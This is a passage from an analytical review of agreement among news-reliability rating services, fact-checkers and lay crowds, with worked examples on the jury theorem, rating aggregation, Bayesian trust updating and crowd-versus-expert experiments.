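Pratelli and Petrocchi then matched the services' criteria by their definitions and checked how often the verdicts coincided. Agreement was 97% on whether articles were biased and 94% on whether headlines were accurate, but only 19% on disclosure of funding and 23% on statements of editorial principles. One would expect the reverse, since bias is a matter of judgment and anyone can look up whether a site has published a statement about its funding.

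The high figures may be less impressive than they look, because these were established national and local outlets and nearly all of them may have passed on bias with both services. The low figures are harder to explain by chance, since two raters deciding by coin toss would agree about half the time. Where agreement was near 20%, one service probably passed most outlets on a criterion and the other failed them. Pratelli and Petrocchi suggest several reasons: some criteria matched only in part, the services assessed the outlets at different times, and computer scientists assessed them for GDI while journalists may have assessed them for NewsGuard. A program trained to detect disclosures using one service's verdicts would score badly when tested against the other's.

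### Agreement on single articles and claims

Fact-checkers who judge single articles agree only moderately. Allen, Arechar and colleagues hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to research 207 articles for *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021). Facebook supplied the articles, many of which its software had flagged as possibly misleading. The fact-checkers spent up to half an hour on each article. They scored it on seven scales, including accuracy and objectivity, and classified it as true, misleading or false, or said they could not tell.

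The scores of the three fact-checkers had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62, and individual pairs ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. All three chose the same category for 49% of the articles, two of the three did so for 42%, and all three differed on 9% (kappa = 0.38). They agreed less on the 109 political articles (r = 0.56) than on the other 98 (r = 0.69). When the researchers discussed the disagreements with the fact-checkers after a trial round, they found reasoned differences of opinion, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation. Four professional journalists who rated the same articles did not agree much better, with an average correlation of 0.67. But the journalists' average score correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average score, so a good part of the disagreement was individual and cancelled out in the averages.

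These correlations are lower than the highest ones between sets of domain-level ratings. That does not prove that articles are harder to judge than sources, because Facebook's selection left out many of the easy cases that a sample of websites ranging from Reuters to Infowars includes.

Measured agreement between fact-checking organisations depends heavily on how researchers count near misses. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues compared verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact, two large American fact-checking sites. An appendix reports that the raw ratings conflicted on 228 of the 749 claims both sites had checked. After the researchers examined these by hand and adjusted for minor differences between the rating scales, only one conflict remained. According to *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), it arose because PolitiFact had taken "anyone"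 to mean "any American".

Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. According to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, the two fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49 of 77 shared statements and close ratings to 22 more, for an agreement of about 92%. Allen and colleagues cite the same study for an agreement of 0.47. Both figures are fair summaries, but the 92% counts close ratings as agreement, while the 0.47 is a stricter measure. Allen and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.66 between PolitiFact and FactCheck.org.

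Fact-checkers rarely choose the same claims to check. The 749 matches were 6.4% of the claims that Lee and colleagues examined, and Lim's 77 were a similar share of PolitiFact's 1,178. MBFC's factual grades also depend on which claims fact-checkers choose, because they rely heavily on failed fact checks.

### Journals and health information

Academic publishing has a similar problem with "predatory" journals, which charge authors a fee and publish their papers with little or no peer review. *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* (Strinzel, Severin and colleagues, 2019) compared two lists of suspect journals, one by the librarian Jeffrey Beall and one by the company Cabells, with two lists of approved journals, one by Cabells and one by the Directory of Open Access Journals. Contradictions were rare. Each list contained between 1,404 and 12,357 journals, but only 72 journals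 were on both a suspect list and an approved one. However, a journal may be missing from a list only because nobody has looked at it, so the small overlap is weak evidence of how often the compilers would agree on the same journal.

The approved lists gave most weight to transparency, and the suspect lists to ethics and professional standards. Neither kind put much emphasis on the quality of peer review, which matters most but is hard to check from outside. Transparency and NewsGuard's disclosure criteria are both attractive because outsiders can verify them.

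For health information, the best-known instrument is DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging written material about treatments. It has 15 questions and a final one about overall quality, each scored from 1 to 5. Charnock, Shepperd and colleagues introduced it in *DISCERN* (1999) and measured agreement on the overall score with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.53 among an expert panel, 0.40 among professional providers of health information, and 0.23 among members of self-help groups. All three groups used the same questionnaire, so shared criteria alone didn't ensure agreement. People agreed more if they had experience with the instrument and professional knowledge of health information. DISCERN rates a leaflet or a page, not its publisher, so these figures should be grouped with those for single articles.

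### Accuracy or shared bias

Experts might agree because they share a prejudice, and in the United States the usual suspicion is that they favour the left.

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, looked up the NewsGuard scores of outlets that the company AllSides had classified by political leaning. The Washington Examiner reported that outlets on the left averaged 91 and those on the right 66. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, presents the 25-point gap as proof of bias. According to InfluenceWatch, NewsGuard had answered an earlier version of the study by noting that the Center's own website scored highly, but one high score does little to explain a difference between averages.

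There is little serious dispute that right-leaning sources get lower ratings than left-leaning ones. According to Giglietto's summary of work by Lühring and colleagues, right-leaning sources in NewsGuard's whole database average 26.4 and left-leaning ones 60.6, a gap of 34 points, though only a third of the sources have a political label. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* says the company gives low ratings to 29% of right-leaning outlets and 2.9% of left-leaning ones. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) uses a list of 3,211 news sites, drawn mainly from MBFC, in which most of the unreliable sites with a political label are on the extreme right.

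Lühring and colleagues think the gap reflects how the sites behave. In a statement from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, Lühring says that the American media system is "flooded" with right-wing sources that tend not to follow professional editorial practices. Small partisan sites would lose points for that whatever their politics. To test whether the choice of sites was biased, the team checked by hand for missing sources in the United States, Britain and Germany. They found that NewsGuard had overlooked almost no site with substantial traffic, and that its omissions did not favour either side. The gap also appears in Germany and Austria, where left-leaning sources score nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones.

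The coverage check is good evidence against biased selection, at least in those three countries. The omissions may be more serious elsewhere. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) found that the most widely shared sites NewsGuard had not rated included genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India.

The argument about editorial practices is weaker. It explains why small sites get low scores, but the Media Research Center's list included Fox News, the New York Post and The Daily Wire, which are not small. It also depends on NewsGuard's criteria being sound, although a site can lose points for poor disclosure even when its reporting is accurate. Lühring also cites studies that found more misinformation on the right. Some of those studies probably used source ratings to identify misinformation, in which case they can't be used to defend the ratings.

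Critics often point to the raters' own politics. The Washington Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who had given money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who had given to Republicans. These donations are a reason to check the ratings, but they don't show that the ratings are wrong. Ad Fontes provides a better test because its panels are politically balanced and still produce a large gap. Partisanship among the analysts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although they all follow the company's method. The fact-checkers' scores don't fit a simple preference for the left, since the fact-checkers rated Common Dreams and Raw Story below Breitbart.

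*Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026), by Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, makes a different criticism, from the left. It argues that rating services agree because they share the political common sense of their time, including the idea that accurate reporting is centrist reporting. The owner of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), who is not a journalist, makes all its final decisions, and its website describes its method as "not a tested scientific method". Yet the researchers found mentions of MBFC in 372 academic papers, many of which called it an independent fact-checking organisation.

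MBFC does mix bias into its factual grade, but the effect is limited. One-sidedness counts for 10% of a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is best. A completely one-sided site with no other faults would therefore score 1.0, and MBFC grades anything from 0.1 to 1.9 as "high". One-sidedness can push a borderline site down a grade, but it can't make an accurate site "low". The proposed explanation for the agreement, that the services seek neutrality by sampling average people, also fits some raters better than others. It is roughly true of Ad Fontes's mixed panels but not of NewsGuard's journalists or the eight professional fact-checkers, though those two groups could still share the assumptions of their profession.

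A researcher with a NewsGuard licence could get better evidence by recalculating the gap using only the two criteria that concern false content and responsible reporting, since NewsGuard records a separate verdict on each criterion. If most of the gap disappeared, the disclosure rules would be responsible for it. If it remained, someone would have to check the content itself, as Broniatowski and colleagues did with health posts. A test of political bias would compare left-leaning and right-leaning sites that have the same score.

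Suppose left-leaning sites with a NewsGuard score of 50 published false claims in 10 of every 100 articles. If right-leaning sites with the same score also did so in 10, a score of 50 would mean the same on both sides. If right-leaning sites with that score did so in only four, and left-leaning sites needed a score of 75 to do as well, NewsGuard would be marking right-leaning sites down by 25 points. The people checking the articles would have to come from both sides and work without seeing the ratings. They would also need a large sample, because even professionals agree less about political articles than about others.

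Outsiders can't easily run such tests. Lühring and her co-authors largely defend NewsGuard, but in their slides for *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025) they say of its database that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it". NewsGuard let Lin and colleagues print the scores of only five sites when they published their comparison.

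## When many weak judgments can replace an expert: the theory

Outsiders who cannot validate professional ratings could instead collect many cheaper judgments from readers or programs, even if each is often wrong. The quality of the combined verdict depends on how accurate the individual judges are and how often they make the same mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785.

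### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a site is reliable, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Suppose also that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a larger odd-sized group is then more likely to have a correct majority, and that chance approaches 100% as the group grows.

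Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. With 25 voters, at least 13 have to be right:

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k), for k = 13 to 25

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 25. The sum is about 0.85. It would take 41 such voters to match an expert who is right 90% of the time.

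If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.31, and a larger group would do worse. A crowd may be able to replace an expert, but giving its members the same vote as the expert can make the decision less accurate. If two voters who are right 60% of the time join the 90% expert and the three decide by majority, they are right only 79% of the time.

Real voters are almost never independent. Secret ballots stop people from copying each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which tend to make them right or wrong together. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, for instance, the American College of Pediatricians' professional-looking page probably misled most of the students in the same way.

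Suppose three-quarters of sites are easy to judge, so each voter is right about them 70% of the time, and the rest are misleading, so each voter is right about them only 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority vote among 25 voters is now correct for 74% of sites, instead of the 85% expected if each voter had a 60% chance of being right about every site. Even a million voters would be correct for only 75%, because a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong about the misleading sites.

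Theorists have tried to save the theorem by assuming that votes are independent once the shared evidence is held fixed. That is more plausible, but some of the shared evidence will be misleading, and voters who see it will usually be wrong. A weaker assumption allows for this. It says that a voter's chance of being right, given the shared evidence, is at least as likely to be above 50% by any given margin as below 50% by that margin. Large crowds are then "fallible but better than small groups" (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012). Their accuracy rises with size but levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way, which comes to 75% in the example.

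### How far averaging can go

Reliability ratings are usually scores, not votes, so the practical question is how closely the average of n raters' scores follows an expert benchmark. Let r be the correlation between one rater's scores and the benchmark, and c the correlation between two raters' scores. For simplicity, suppose r is the same for every rater and c for every pair. Rescale each rater's scores and the benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, then add up the raters' scores.

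The covariance of this sum with the benchmark is nr, because each rater contributes r. The variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)c, because each rater contributes 1 and each rater's overlap with the n − 1 others contributes c every time. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances, so:

correlation with benchmark = nr / √[n + n(n − 1)c] = r√n / √[1 + (n − 1)c]

Dividing the sum by n to get an average leaves the correlation unchanged. With r = 0.25, c = 0.10 and n = 26, the correlation is 0.25 × 5.10 / √3.5, or about 0.68. The average is fairly good even though each rater is barely informative. As n grows, the correlation rises toward an upper limit of r/√c, which is 0.79 here.

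| Number of raters | c = 0.0625 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 26 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Ceiling | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

The first column uses c = r², the correlation the raters' judgments would have if they had nothing in common except the quality that the benchmark measures. Any correlation above r² comes from something else the raters share, such as a prejudice, which averaging does not remove.

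In the middle column, 15 weak raters would be enough to match the average correlation of 0.62 between Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers, but in the last column no number of raters would be enough. Experiments with lay readers have measured where real crowds fall.

Reducing the overlap between raters can help more than adding raters. With 26 raters, lowering c from 0.10 to 0.08 gives 0.74, while doubling the crowd to 52 and leaving c at 0.10 gives 0.73. This supports recruiting people who make different mistakes, such as people from opposing political camps, as long as they are about as accurate as the existing raters.

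A low ceiling may come from noise in the benchmark rather than from the crowd. If a single fact-checker supplies the benchmark, even an unlimited panel of equally good fact-checkers would correlate with it at only 0.62/√0.62, or about 0.79. A crowd that reached 0.79 against one fact-checker could therefore be as good as that panel.

### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

An equal-weighted average wastes information if some raters are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed that raters can be weighted properly without a list of correct answers with which to grade them. They were concerned with errors in patients' medical records, and their method estimates how often each observer errs.

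Three raters are enough to show how this can work. Suppose their errors are independent and each rater is as accurate on reliable sites as on unreliable ones. If rater A is right with probability a and rater B with probability b, the probability that both are right or both are wrong, and so agree, is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). We can call 2a − 1 rater A's edge, which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The product of any two raters' edges can therefore be calculated from how often they agree.

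Suppose A and B agree on 74% of sites, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The products of each pair's edges are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. Without using any correct answers, the same method shows that B is right 80% of the time and C 60%.

Dawid and Skene's method is more general. It estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true answer, so it can allow for a harsh rater who catches every bad site but also fails many good ones. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes the procedure, which repeats two steps until the estimates stabilize. The first step uses the current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible answer for every item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each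 rater's error rates.

Computer scientists have applied a similar loop to websites that make conflicting claims, under the name "truth discovery". As Pasternack and Roth, in *Generalized Fact-Finding*, describe such algorithms, they compute a source's trustworthiness from how believable its claims are, and a claim's believability from how trustworthy its sources are. TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2008, is an early example. A simplified version is easy to run by hand, here with three invented sites and four claims:

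| Site | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | true | false | true | true |
| L | true | false | false | no report |
| M | false | true | true | false |

All three sites start with equal trust. The support for an answer is the combined trust of the sites that give it, divided by the combined trust of all sites that report on the claim. "True" has support of 2/3 on claim 1 and 1/2 on claim 4, where K and M are tied. A site's new trust is the average support for its answers. For K, that is (0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.63. The next round recalculates support using the new trust values.

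| Round | Claim 1 "true" | Claim 2 "false" | Claim 3 "true" | Claim 4 "true" | Trust in K | Trust in L | Trust in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

A simple vote could not settle claim 4. The algorithm favors K's position because K agreed with the other sites more often on the first three claims. It also slightly lowers its confidence in claim 3, because M, one of the two sites that support that claim, is now trusted less.

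### Why agreement needs an anchor

In the example with three raters, the square of A's edge was 0.64, so the edge could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. A would then be right only 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. A and B would still agree on 74% of sites (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), and the other agreement rates would not change either. The data fit equally well if every estimated answer is flipped, and more data of the same kind would not show which set of answers is correct. Analysts usually choose between them by assuming that most raters do better than chance, which is reasonable for ordinary readers but less so when an organised group has decided to attack or promote a site.

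Copying is harder to deal with. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time and B 80%, but C now copies B. B and C agree on everything, and A agrees with each of them on 74% of sites. The same calculation now gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A 74%, so it ranks the most accurate rater last. TruthFinder's basic formula is also vulnerable to copying because it treats each additional site as an independent chance of being right. Ten sites that are each trusted at 50% would give a claim a confidence of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, even if nine of them had reprinted the tenth. TruthFinder includes a damping factor to reduce this overconfidence, but the factor does not identify who copied whom.

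Some methods look for shared mistakes as signs of copying. If two sites print the same wrong birth date, they probably got it from the same place. A shared wrong verdict of "reliable" or "unreliable" is a much weaker clue, because there is only one way to get such a verdict wrong.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second source adds evidence. Suppose a news agency would run a story with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Its report multiplies the odds that the story is true by 4. A report from an independent agency of the same quality would multiply them by 4 again, for a total of 16. A site that reprints everything from the first agency adds nothing, so the total stays at 4. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves that the same holds for a site that reprints only 40% of the agency's stories, if it is just as likely to pick a false one as a true one. The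 site adds evidence for a story only if it is more likely to reprint true stories than false ones. If it checks them and reprints 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, a reprint multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, for a total of 6.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Repetition can be informative if the reader does not know how good the original source is. For example, an editor who subscribes only to news agencies with a record of accuracy is vouching for them, even without checking today's story.

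An anchor is outside knowledge that settles what agreement leaves open. A small anchor may be enough to rule out the flipped solution. If A is either 90% or 10% accurate, correctly judging a single site whose status is certain multiplies the odds that A is 90% accurate by nine. Handling shared errors requires a larger anchor, with enough known answers about the kinds of sites that might mislead everybody. A modest set of expert ratings could serve this purpose for a much larger crowd, but this would remove gatekeepers only in the weak sense.

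Too few known answers can also mislead researchers when they choose a method. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve truth-discovery methods, including majority voting and TruthFinder, and used synthetic data to show that the comparison is biased when few correct answers are known. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every situation on the open web, and their system, VERA, can combine several.

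### Learning about a source from its reports

Readers often have only one source in front of them and must judge both the source and its claim at the same time. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two Bayesian models of how to do this, that is, models in which people revise probabilities according to Bayes' rule. In the one by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Let h be the reader's probability that the claim is true and t the probability that the source is reliable. If a random source affirms claims half the time, then after the source affirms this one:

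new h = h(1 + t) / [h(1 + t) + (1 − h)(1 − t)]

new t = 2ht / (2ht + 1 − t)

Suppose two readers visit an unfamiliar site, and each gives it a 50% chance of being reliable. The site makes a claim that the first reader considers 90% likely and the second considers 10% likely.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, before and after | 90% → 96% | 10% → 25% |
| Trust in the site, before and after | 50% → 64% | 50% → 17% |
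| Belief in a second claim, before and after | 50% → 82% | 50% → 58% |

The second claim is about a new subject, on which neither reader had a view. The site's report makes the first reader nearly certain but leaves the second almost as unsure as before.

Both readers have followed the rules of probability, and discounting a source can be sensible. Somebody who claims that the Earth is flat should lose credibility, to use an example from *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019). But readers with mistaken opinions will discount the sources that could correct them. People do seem to revise their trust in roughly this way, at least in simple experiments such as those in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018).

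Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who received ten reports from one source and initially trusted it at about 66%. They used both the Bovens-Hartmann model and one by Erik Olsson, in which a source can also be systematically wrong. Readers who revised their trust after each report were hardly more accurate than readers who never revised it. Neither kind noticed if the source always lied, because its reports were as consistent as those of a truthful source. This is the flipped solution again. Telling the readers how often such claims are true helped in some cases, but if that rate was very high or very low, they practically ignored the reports. In an earlier paper, *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018), Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow had identified conditions in which no strategy for judging the quality of evidence helps.

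Talking to others can entrench the problem. von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents who received evidence that was right 66% of the time and could share their conclusions. Agents who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the group split into lasting camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite view, even though the agents had no preference for either conclusion.

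When a crowd rates news sites, discounting tends to make members of the same political camp commit the same errors, which raises c. Giving both camps equal weight cancels these errors only to the extent that the camps err in opposite directions.

### How a novice can choose between experts

A reader who knows nothing about a subject can't check a source against their own opinion. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson has to decide which of two disagreeing apparent experts to believe without becoming an expert too. He considers five kinds of evidence the layperson could use.

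The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but usually cannot check the technical premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, that may be a reason to trust the first, although a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Counting the experts on each side helps only if they are at least partly independent. Credentials and ratings by other experts are useful too, but the novice then has to judge whether the people who gave them are reliable.

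Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study that found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Lateral reading relies mostly on evidence about interests and biases, and on other people's ratings.

The fifth kind, track records, may be the best, because a layperson can often check a prediction that only an expert could have made. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have some special knowledge, even if the novice doesn't understand it. Novices who have verified a few experts this way can reasonably give some credence to the people those experts train or recommend.

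Judging sources by their track records does not depend on anyone's credentials, and it comes closest to doing without gatekeepers in the strong sense. But track records are often unavailable. A juror cannot look up the past performance of rival expert witnesses, as Goldman points out, and many disputed claims never get a clear answer. Because reliability varies by subject, the record also has to cover the kind of claim the reader wants to check.

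## Experiments comparing lay crowds with fact-checkers

Few sources have a track record that readers can check, so researchers have mostly tested lay crowds against professional fact-checkers. They ask both groups to rate the same websites or articles and measure how closely their ratings agree.

### Trust in named sources

The best-known test is Pennycook and Rand's *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). It covered 60 news sites, of which 20 were mainstream outlets and 40 either were hyperpartisan (covering real events in a slanted and misleading way) or published made-up stories. The participants were 1,010 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 970 people from Lucid, a survey service whose sample resembled the US population. They saw the name of each site and said whether they recognised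 it and how much they trusted it on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same sites.

The researchers averaged Democrats' and Republicans' ratings separately and gave each party equal weight. The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings. Partisans disagreed about mainstream outlets, but less than one might expect. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans gave CNN 0.34 and the right-wing site Breitbart 0.27, according to CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019). Democrats gave Fox News 0.34 and the left-wing blog Crooks and Liars 0.19.

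Much of the 0.90 correlation between laypeople and fact-checkers comes from the mix of sites. Rand told MIT Sloan that it was the highest correlation he had ever obtained, and that it was so high because neither group trusted the fake or hyperpartisan sites. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren’t great at judging news sources* (2019) notes that the two groups disagreed much more about the mainstream outlets.

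Mixing mainstream outlets with far less trusted sites can by itself produce a high correlation between the two groups' scores. As a rough calculation, suppose both groups score the 20 mainstream outlets far above the other 40 sites, with a gap between the two averages of four times the standard deviation within each set. The overall correlation would be 0.78 even if the groups' scores were uncorrelated within each set, and 0.89 if they correlated at 0.5 within each set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a crowd can separate established news organisations from notorious sites, but weak evidence that it can tell a good regional newspaper from a mediocre one.

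### Unfamiliar sites and Facebook's survey

Pennycook and Rand wanted to evaluate a plan Facebook announced in January 2018 to survey its users about which news sources they trusted and show more from the trusted ones. Nieman Lab (2018) reported that Facebook would discard answers from people who did not recognise a source. In the experiment, discarding these answers badly damaged the ratings, even though someone who has never heard of a site has no evidence about it. The averages below come from CJR and MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

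| Raters | Mainstream | Hyperpartisan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Democrats | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| All Republicans | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Both parties, equal weight | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Democrats who knew the site | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Republicans who knew the site | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Both parties, equal weight, who knew the site | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Only about 15% of participants recognised the hyperpartisan sites and 9% the fake ones. Rand told MIT News that the people who know fake news outlets are mostly those who like them. Facebook's rule would therefore have left the rating of such sites mostly to people who like them.

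Keeping everyone's answers has a different drawback, because people distrust almost any site they don't know, including the good ones. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, repeated the experiment with 89 sites and found that participants recognised only 30% of the sites they saw. Participants rated mainstream sites 0.74 points higher than the others on the 1-to-5 scale. Among equally familiar sites, the difference was only 0.34 points. More than half of the crowd's apparent ability to spot bad sites may therefore have come from recognising famous ones.

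This is a serious limitation for rating little-known sources. If one American in a thousand has heard of a careful specialist newsletter, a survey of 1,000 people will include about one who knows it, and most of the others will distrust it. A critic writing for Good Authority saw the opposite danger in Facebook's survey, that a site could earn undeserved trust by choosing a credible-sounding name.

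Facebook's survey never provided a public test. CJR reported that, by January 2019, the company had not published the scores or described their effects, except to say that "broadly trusted news organizations" got a boost.

### Attempts to game the ratings

People might answer honestly in an academic survey but not in one that determines what others see. Epstein and colleagues tested this with 984 Americans, who each rated 30 sites. They told half the participants that the overall results would go to Facebook, so that users would see more content from trusted sites and less from distrusted ones.

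Participants who received the message answered in a slightly more partisan way, but the shifts among Democrats and Republicans were about equal and cancelled out in the balanced average. That average correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.877 with the message and 0.868 without it. Agreement with the fact-checkers differed more between parties than between conditions. Democrats' ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at about 0.89 in both conditions, and Republicans' at 0.73 without the message and 0.69 with it.

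Balancing raters by party doesn't protect the ratings if only one side cheats. But in Pennycook and Rand's data, mainstream outlets averaged 2.6 on the 1-to-5 scale and hyperpartisan sites averaged 1.8. To lift a typical hyperpartisan site to the mainstream average, about 40% of one party's raters would have to give it a 5 instead of a 1. That is unlikely among randomly invited people, most of whom care little about politics. Manipulation is much easier if raters can volunteer, because an organised group can sign up together. People might also try harder to manipulate the ratings if Facebook itself were asking.

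### Judging articles from their headlines

To avoid penalising obscure sites for being unfamiliar, Epstein and colleagues suggested that raters could judge individual articles without knowing who published them, and a platform could average the scores for each site. This would work only if crowds can judge articles, which is harder than recognising names.

Allen and colleagues tested this with the 207 articles that their three fact-checkers had researched. They recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Raters spent an average of 36 seconds on each article, and half of the raters also saw the publisher's web address. The researchers then drew simulated crowds of different sizes from these ratings, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

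When raters saw the publisher, the ratings of a crowd of 22 correlated at 0.66 with the average rating of the three fact-checkers. With 26 raters, the AUC for telling true articles from the rest was 0.86. It was at least 0.90 for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the other articles. Seeing the publisher raised the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06.

Since two fact-checkers correlated with each other at only 0.62 on average, Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd could match professionals. That comparison favours the crowd. They compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other, and an average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. The averaging formula used earlier for crowds gives a fairer standard. If any two fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, a fourth should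 correlate with the average of the other three at

0.62 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.62) = 0.72

The crowd's 0.66 is slightly below that. By the same formula, the crowd would correlate with a single fact-checker at about 0.57, compared with 0.62 for another fact-checker. The paper's supplement supports this, as *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) points out. When both are judged by their agreement with a single fact-checker, even fifty laypeople do slightly worse than one professional.

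The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Allen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.71 for the crowd, but this accounts only for which laypeople were sampled. A standard calculation that accounts for which articles were chosen gives about 0.58 to 0.73. The benchmark of 0.72 is even less certain because it rests on three fact-checkers. One pair's ratings correlated at 0.53 and another's at 0.81, and using those figures in the formula would give benchmarks of 0.64 and 0.87. However, when Resnick and colleagues had four journalists rate a larger set of articles, the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at 0.73, so 0.72 is at least plausible.

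The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on political and non-political articles. Allen and colleagues concluded that the crowd did particularly well on politics, where the fact-checkers agreed less with one another. By the same formula, a fourth fact-checker would reach about 0.67 on political articles and 0.77 on the others. The crowd comes closer to a fact-checker's level of agreement on politics largely because that level is lower there.

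Ten raters cost about $0.90 per article. If 20 articles were enough to judge a site, rating it would cost $18, and rating all 554,378 domains that Broniatowski and colleagues found in health posts would cost about $10 million. That is cheap for work that would take NewsGuard centuries, but the estimate is optimistic because wages have changed since 2020, ratings go out of date, and many of those domains don't publish anything like news articles. Averaging over 20 articles would remove much of the noise, but the crowd would still overrate a site that consistently wrote plausible headlines for false stories.

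### Fresh articles from low-quality sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a much less encouraging result. They repeatedly took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear leaning. About 90 ordinary Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. Together they made 12,883 judgments of 135 articles.

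The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the correct answer. *A Modest Ox*, their article in Tech Policy Press, reports that crowds that simply voted gave that answer less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker agreed with the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. A machine-learning program that combined the votes of 25 people did better than simple voting, giving the correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

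Chance could account for some of the gap. With 135 articles, a ten-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of roughly eleven points if the two groups' results are treated as separate samples. But the study also differed from Allen and colleagues' study in several ways that could matter.

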